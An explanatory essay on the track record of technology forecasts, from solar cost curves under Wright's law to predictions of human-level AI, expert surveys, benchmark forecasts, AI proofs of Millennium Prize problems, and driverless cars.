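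Solar modules thus progressed faster than the trend, as did most of the technologies that Meng and colleagues studied. In the 53 older records, however, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than Farmer and Lafond's method predicted at horizons beyond 11 years. Adjusting the trend to correct one set of errors would have made the other worse.

### Wright's law

The main rival to extrapolating over time is a rule that the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

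cost = a × z^(−w).

Here z is cumulative production, a is a constant and w measures how quickly costs fall as z grows. Every doubling of z cuts the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 20%, w is about 0.32.

While production grows exponentially, Wright's law and extrapolation over time give nearly the same answer. Way and colleagues report that the energy the world gets from solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years. If cumulative production grows at that rate, it doubles every 1.9 years, and a learning rate of 20% makes costs fall by about 11% a year. If growth slows to 10% a year, Wright's law implies that costs fall by only 3% a year, while a forecaster who extrapolates over time still expects 11%.

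Most of the available data come from periods of exponential growth, which makes it hard to distinguish Wright's law from extrapolation over time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, though Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie with extrapolation over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

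Waiting for cheap solar panels makes sense for a government if costs fall with time regardless, but it delays the fall if costs drop because people build panels. The statistics can't show which explanation is right, because low costs also increase sales, so production and costs may each affect the other. Way and colleagues accept that production does not lower costs directly, and treat it as a measurable stand-in for effort and research.

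Tests of Wright's law also use information that forecasters don't have in practice. Way and colleagues applied the law to past data on solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the forecast's 95% range. But the forecasts used the amounts that were actually installed later. Someone forecasting in 2000 would have had to estimate future installations, and the IEA's estimate was 18 gigawatts.

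Way and colleagues then used the law to estimate what the world's energy system would cost until 2070. They compared a fast transition away from fossil fuels by about 2050, a slow one by about 2070, and a future in which fossil fuels stay dominant. The fast transition had about an 80% chance of being cheaper than the fossil-fuel future, even without counting damage from climate change. It required more spending on the electricity grid in 2050, about $670 billion against $530 billion, but cheaper energy more than offset this. The expected saving in present value was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and about $5 trillion at 5%.

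The 80% depends on the world installing solar panels, wind turbines and batteries at the assumed pace, which Way and colleagues did not try to forecast. It also depends on the method staying accurate for up to fifty years, but tests of it covered at most twenty. Their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. Their central estimates are well below those of the big energy models. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent studies finding that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

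### Where extrapolation fails

Forecasts based on short records are much less certain. With five yearly changes instead of 33, and the same σ, the bracket in the formula rises from 13 to 30 for a ten-year forecast, and from 32 to 100 for a twenty-year forecast. The twenty-year range then runs from a nineteenth of the central forecast to nineteen times as much, without accounting for the difficulty of estimating σ from five numbers. Way and colleagues' forecasts for electrolysers, whose record is short and erratic, were less accurate than their other forecasts. *The structure of technological learning* shows that electrolyser forecasts also depend on whether analysts assume that experience with one design or in one country lowers costs elsewhere. Different defensible assumptions lead to materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

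Many technologies have no downward cost trend to extrapolate. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond left out included petrol, sugar, crude oil and nuclear electricity. According to Way and colleagues, costs have stayed roughly constant after inflation for the vast majority of technologies. One of their examples is carbon capture (trapping carbon dioxide before it reaches the air), which has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. Solar power is one of a small group of exceptions, and people study it so closely because it became so cheap. An engineer with a new device and no sales has no cost history to use in judging whether it will become cheaper too.

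A steady trend can also change. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely since the start of the space age, but that costs began to fall faster with experience around 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 a kilogram today to $300 in 2040, assuming that the mass launched into orbit keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. Berkeley Lab reports that the learning rate for onshore wind also jumped, to between two and four times its long-term level over five years, and calls the recent fall in cost a historical anomaly. Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks, so their error ranges allow for them only to the extent that breaks of similar size occurred in the old data.

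A break in a trend is hard to recognise while it is happening. In the mid-2000s solar modules stopped getting cheaper for several years because manufacturers could not get enough purified silicon. A forecaster in 2008 might reasonably have decided that the long decline in prices was over. New silicon factories then opened, and prices fell faster than before. Prices rose again in early 2021 for the same reason, and Gambhir warned that there might be a limit to how far they could fall. By 2024 Chinese modules cost less than half as much.

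## Predicted dates for human-level machine intelligence

Forecasters cannot extrapolate the cost of a machine that can do whatever a person can, because there is no record of past costs. To predict when such a machine will arrive, they have mostly relied on judgement, sometimes helped by a trend in computer hardware. These predictions go back to 1950, so many of the predicted dates have passed.

### Turing's forecast for 2000

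In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of about a billion bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

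Turing's forecast of computer memory was accurate. He expected computers to store about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, by around 2000, and a typical home computer sold that year had 64 or 128 megabytes. His forecast implied nearly a 6,000-fold increase over the Manchester computer he worked with, which stored about 174,000 bits.

Turing had less evidence for his guess that a billion bits would be enough. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from ten billion bits to a million billion. He favoured the low end, and thought people used only a small part of that capacity for higher kinds of thinking. He calculated that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand bits a day, could fill the computer's memory in fifty years. He also suggested that it would be quicker to write a program that resembled a child's mind and then teach it.

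No program met Turing's standard in open conversation by 2000. In 2014 one that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges in London, though the boy's age and imperfect English excused many of its mistakes. Better evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported on five-minute games much like Turing's. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time when they had not, both above the 30% Turing's standard required. But they also picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's sentences into questions, 23% of the time, which suggests that 30% was a lower bar than Turing probably realised.

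Fye and colleagues' scoring rule allows a fifty-year forecast to be off by up to 15 years, so Turing's forecast succeeds only if the 2014 program counts. His guess about memory was far too low for the method that eventually worked. Meta's Llama 3.1, which interrogators picked as the human 56% of the time in the 2025 games, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). At 16 bits each, the parameters take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing predicted.

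Turing also gave a much later date for a harder test. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made bolder forecasts with a much shorter horizon. In 1956 their program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. In a lecture they published in 1958, they made four predictions for the next ten years.

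| Prediction for 1968 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | In 1997 an audience in Oregon mistook a program's piece for real Bach; critics disagreed about the program's merits |
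| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | This has not happened, though many psychologists describe thinking as information processing |

The predictions about chess and mathematics came true late, each after about forty years instead of ten. Arguably the theorem took longer still, because people had posed the Robbins conjecture and few mathematicians outside algebra cared about it. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians in many fields care about.

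In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Nothing close to that had happened by 1985.

The organisers of the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name thought, in their 1955 proposal, that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines why they were so confident. The organisers included the designer of an IBM computer and the founder of information theory. They had divided the problem into parts, and had often solved hard problems by starting with simple models. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available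 at the time.

Language turned out to be far harder for computers than calculation. The organisers probably didn't expect this because they judged difficulty by human standards. Computers could already do long calculations that only highly trained people could manage, so it was natural to expect them to understand ordinary sentences soon, as any child can. The organisers' machines also had very little memory. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits, less than a ten-thousandth of what Turing thought the imitation game would need.

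Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth proposal's predictions very wrong, which seems a little harsh. The organisers promised only a significant advance on at least one problem, and Newell and Simon brought the Logic Theorist to the workshop. The expectation that the other problems would be solved as quickly proved wrong.

### Dreyfus and the limits of computers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but he predicted its next few years better than the people who worked on it. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND, he described how researchers repeatedly had an early success, made grand claims, met unexpected difficulties and then disappointed everyone. He expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way. He thought computers would have trouble with ambiguous language because people use context to interpret it, and he expected good chess programs to take a long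 time.

Armstrong and colleagues find these predictions remarkably prescient and say Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. Progress on language did stall, and governments cut funding for AI research in the 1970s.

But Dreyfus also wrote that computers might be close to the limit of what they could do. He concluded that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. Two years later he lost a game to an MIT chess program running on a digital computer. In 2011 another digital computer, IBM's Watson, beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz full of puns and indirect clues. Today's language models, which also run on digital computers, handle ambiguous sentences well.

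The language models learn from examples, whereas the programs of 1965 followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Dreyfus was therefore largely right about the method he criticised, but wrong to think that digital computers in general shared its limits. Rutherford had made the same mistake when he ruled out atomic power because one way of splitting atoms wasted energy.

Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues give this little weight, because his 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit. They also think a reader in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the experts over him, because he was an outsider contradicting the people who built the programs, and most outsiders who do that are wrong.

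### Ninety-five predicted dates

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess how well experts in general predict when human-level AI will arrive, which a few famous forecasts can't show. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the stated year if the forecaster gave one with a 50% probability.

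The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. They clustered somewhat at 16 to 25 years after the forecast, a range that included 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed similarly. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that AI experts had no special ability to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive usually do so only a few times in a career and never learn whether they were right. How well they can predict the date also depends on whether human-level AI requires only more work and faster hardware, which people can forecast fairly well, or new ideas, which they can't.

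One explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important and late enough that nobody will hold them to the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala called their evidence for a preferred range weak. They found even less support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

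The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excludes nearly all long-range predictions. And even if people have been saying since the 1950s that human-level machine intelligence is twenty years away, the latest of them could still be right. The past failures only make such a prediction poor evidence of when it will arrive.

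### The spreadsheet error

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It had a column for how each forecaster had reached the date, and one entry was "expert authority". This seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that somebody else had relied on experts. That label appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Sotala thought the label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and both he and Armstrong accepted the correction.

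The expert and non-expert groups were therefore badly mixed. Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both because they had given reasons only on some occasions. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. By the time Grace published the correction, Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the finding in their 2014 paper.

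Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the forecaster's field, and the groups looked fairly different. Among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and only 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers, the shares were 27% and 23%. For futurists they were 47% and 20%, and for everyone else 13% and 50%. Each group was small.

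After the correction, the predictions still disagree widely. They also still cluster, though more weakly, with 36% of all predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The claim that experts and non-experts give the same dates no longer holds. The correction does not show that experts are more accurate, because two groups can give different dates and both be wrong. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to choose to work on it, which could explain much of the optimism among AGI researchers.

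### The large surveys

People who publish a date may not be typical of their field. In 1972, when Simon's twenty-year forecast was still well known, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human level. Most of those who answered said fifty years or more. Surveying a defined group avoids some of this self-selection, though people can still decline to answer.

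Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a 2012–2013 survey of four groups, including the most cited AI researchers. Respondents estimated when there would be an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group.

Grace has led four larger surveys of researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are to consider whether this is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it. A separate question is about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the researchers call full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI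 Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives results for the first three surveys. Results for the fourth are from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
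| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The predicted date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the added ones had similar opinions to the rest. Among the half of respondents whose answers they tested, the change was very unlikely to be due to chance.

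The researchers' forecasts for specific tasks hardly moved. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, in 2022 and 2023, and the average date came only one year closer. The dates for eleven tasks moved later. Tasks that people already expect within ten years have less room to move earlier, but this can't easily explain why some dates moved later. Many respondents may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular problem.

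### How much the question matters

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. To get the dates in the table, the researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. None of the dates is therefore a simple median of the respondents' dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging require judgement. For example, if three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 0%, the mean is 40% but the median is 30%.

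The wording of the question matters much more. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in what years HLMI would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents asked the second way put the 50% date twice as far in the future. A third method was to ask respondents what fraction of the way to human level their own fields had come during their careers, and to extrapolate from that.

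| Method in the 2023 survey | Years ahead | Date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents name years | 17 | 2040 |
| Extrapolation from progress in own field | 19 | 2042 |
| HLMI, both wordings combined | 24 | 2047 |
| HLMI, respondents name probabilities | 34 | 2057 |
| Full automation of labour | 93 | 2116 |

The last row is the strangest, because respondents put full automation 69 years after HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what occupation they could not do. Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave such different dates. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before the question about full automation, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about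 the hardest case may well give a later date. Another possible reason is that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Forecasts also differ widely with respondents' backgrounds. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, compared with about 74 years for those with undergraduate degrees from North America.

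These results make the surveys a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive. The surveys are better evidence of how opinion changes, because their main questions have stayed almost the same. Even the HLMI wording that produced later predictions gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

The low response rates are a problem, though they may not invalidate the results. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace, the organisers paid respondents and described the topic only vaguely in the invitations. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly representative survey would probably give a somewhat earlier date. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

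### Expert opinion in 2026

The survey organisers published the 2042 date in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. The best recent evidence comes from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May 2026.

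In that survey, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, was 2047.

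An 80% chance that AGI is ever built, and a 50% chance that it is built by 2050 if so, give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. News reports could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which would be misleading. The overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s, about 15 years later than the HLMI date from the 2024 survey, even though HLMI includes physical work and so is harder to achieve in most respects.

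On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI would have an impact comparable to or greater than agriculture's by 2040, while their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. These figures need not conflict, since one is an average and the other comes from medians, and AI could have an enormous effect without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

A smaller survey found much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. AGI here meant a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a definition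 much easier to meet than the panel's. About 52% also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held this view while believing that AGI already existed or was at most five years away.

People who forecast AI as a hobby or for a living also tend to give early dates. In a 2025 survey by the AI Futures Project, described in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. The participants chose to take part in a forecasting exercise, so they may have been unusually interested in rapid progress.

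Expert opinion therefore ranges from "already here" to the second half of the century, partly because experts disagree about what counts as human-level. When researchers have repeated a question, the more recent answers have mostly given earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that none of these experts has a track record on the arrival of AGI, which makes their calibration hard to judge.

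Forecasters have a short track record on intermediate milestones toward human-level machine intelligence. In 2025, a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved about 14 years before that deadline.

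## Forecasts of AI results that fell due by 2026

Since 2021, researchers have asked forecasters many precise questions about AI, like the one about the Millennium Prize. Most are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. Forecasters estimate how likely models are to reach each score by a certain date, and on that date anyone can look up the best score. This avoids most of the difficulties Muehlhauser found with older forecasts, but nearly all the questions that have come due had horizons of less than five years.

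### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who studies machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. About 60 to 70 people competed for prizes on the site Hypermind by predicting the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them.

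| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt, whose group created the benchmark, had found even that forecast surprisingly high. The forecasters slightly overestimated performance on altered images.

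The size of the MATH error depended on a single day. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. Luck doesn't explain the error for June 2023, when the best score was 69.6% and the original forecast was 21%.

Some forecasters learned from the surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked a forecast he had published in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result was slightly below the middle of his range and the MMLU result slightly above it. Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MMLU badly wrong again. Most of the sources of improvement that Steinhardt had predicted did contribute, but he had forgotten that larger models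 would also train on more data.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had come due. One was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems.

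| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four events were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 30,000 that all four would happen. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise, which can't prove bad calibration. The specialists did better on all four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over the full set of 38.

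A gold medal is also a somewhat arbitrary threshold, which a Google DeepMind system had missed by one point in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 result was only incremental progress, because one problem was extremely hard and the rest were easy to medium problems of a kind AI could already solve. Forecasters had caught up by March 2025, when the median answer to Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025, though only 15 people had answered.

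The tournament's participants overestimated progress on some climate technologies. The specialists' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule of no change or a simple extrapolation of the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the extrapolation.

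### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and as a group they expected unusually fast progress.

| | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
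| Repairing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion a year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

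The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, and the one for repairing software was too high. The largest error was about revenue. The survey's starting figure was several months old, which explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in the summer of 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts were far more cautious than statements by the heads of AI companies.

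Few of the panel's questions have formally come due, but AI has already passed several of the forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd, a panel member who had expected faster progress than most of the others, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a competitive programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

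Even some forecasts made only eight months ahead were nearly reached within three weeks. The testing group METR measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, by how many hours they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began asking experts and superforecasters what it would be by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

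Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. On such a trend, someone who sees a benchmark score rise from 2% to 4% in a year and expects 6% the next year will guess too low, because the score would reach 8%.

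Todd found that company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. What they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He chose which forecasts to check, so another scorer might find a less uniform pattern, as Epoch AI did for 2025.

When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. They thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of that year. By then, the best models scored about 40% without tools, and a few systems that could search the web or run programs scored around 50%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The tools account for some of the rise from 8%, but clearly not most of it.

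### Famous problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). In September OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

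Almost nobody had expected this so soon. Todd reports the AI researchers' answer from December 2024. The panel's figures come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asked when AI working alone would solve one of the problems, with the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the predictions about the Riemann Hypothesis in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

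| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones | Median about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves one independently | Median December 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s |
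| Terence Tao, mathematician, October 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | "Maybe 2050" |
| Metaculus, November 2026, just before the proof | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 |

Claude did no better. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05%. There were a few exceptions. In December 2024 one man bet at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. The forecast on a Metaculus question from the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, had reached 38% by November 2025, but the question was about who would solve the next problem, not when.

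LEAP panellists who gave low probabilities noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and argued that language models could apply known techniques but not invent new concepts. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Those who gave high probabilities pointed out that proofs are easy to verify, which helps in training AI. They also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. His date was only about two months early, though another company solved one first.

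The panel's forecasts look worse than they are because its question depends on the Clay Institute's rules. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he put the chance for 2027 at 2% because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will almost certainly score well, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The 2030 question may also depend on the institute, which hasn't decided whether to award the Riemann prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

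AI has also improved quickly at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) recounts a 2025 podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Results from 2026 support Cowen's forecast. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In a separate contest that summer, ten human professionals still scored higher than the ten best AI forecasters, but by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the 0.26-point gap indistinguishable from chance.

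### Driverless cars

The best-known overoptimistic forecasts about AI concern self-driving cars. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, and John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

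In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. A forecast of driverless taxis by 2020 was right under Kott and Perconti's rule, which requires only that a working system exist. The promises failed badly as forecasts of use. Zimmer had predicted that driverless cars would provide a majority of rides by 2021, but the institute estimates that they provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Ford gave up its project in 2022.

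By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analyzed over 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Waymo had just stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, after several cars drove into a closed construction area in California and the state barred them from freeways.

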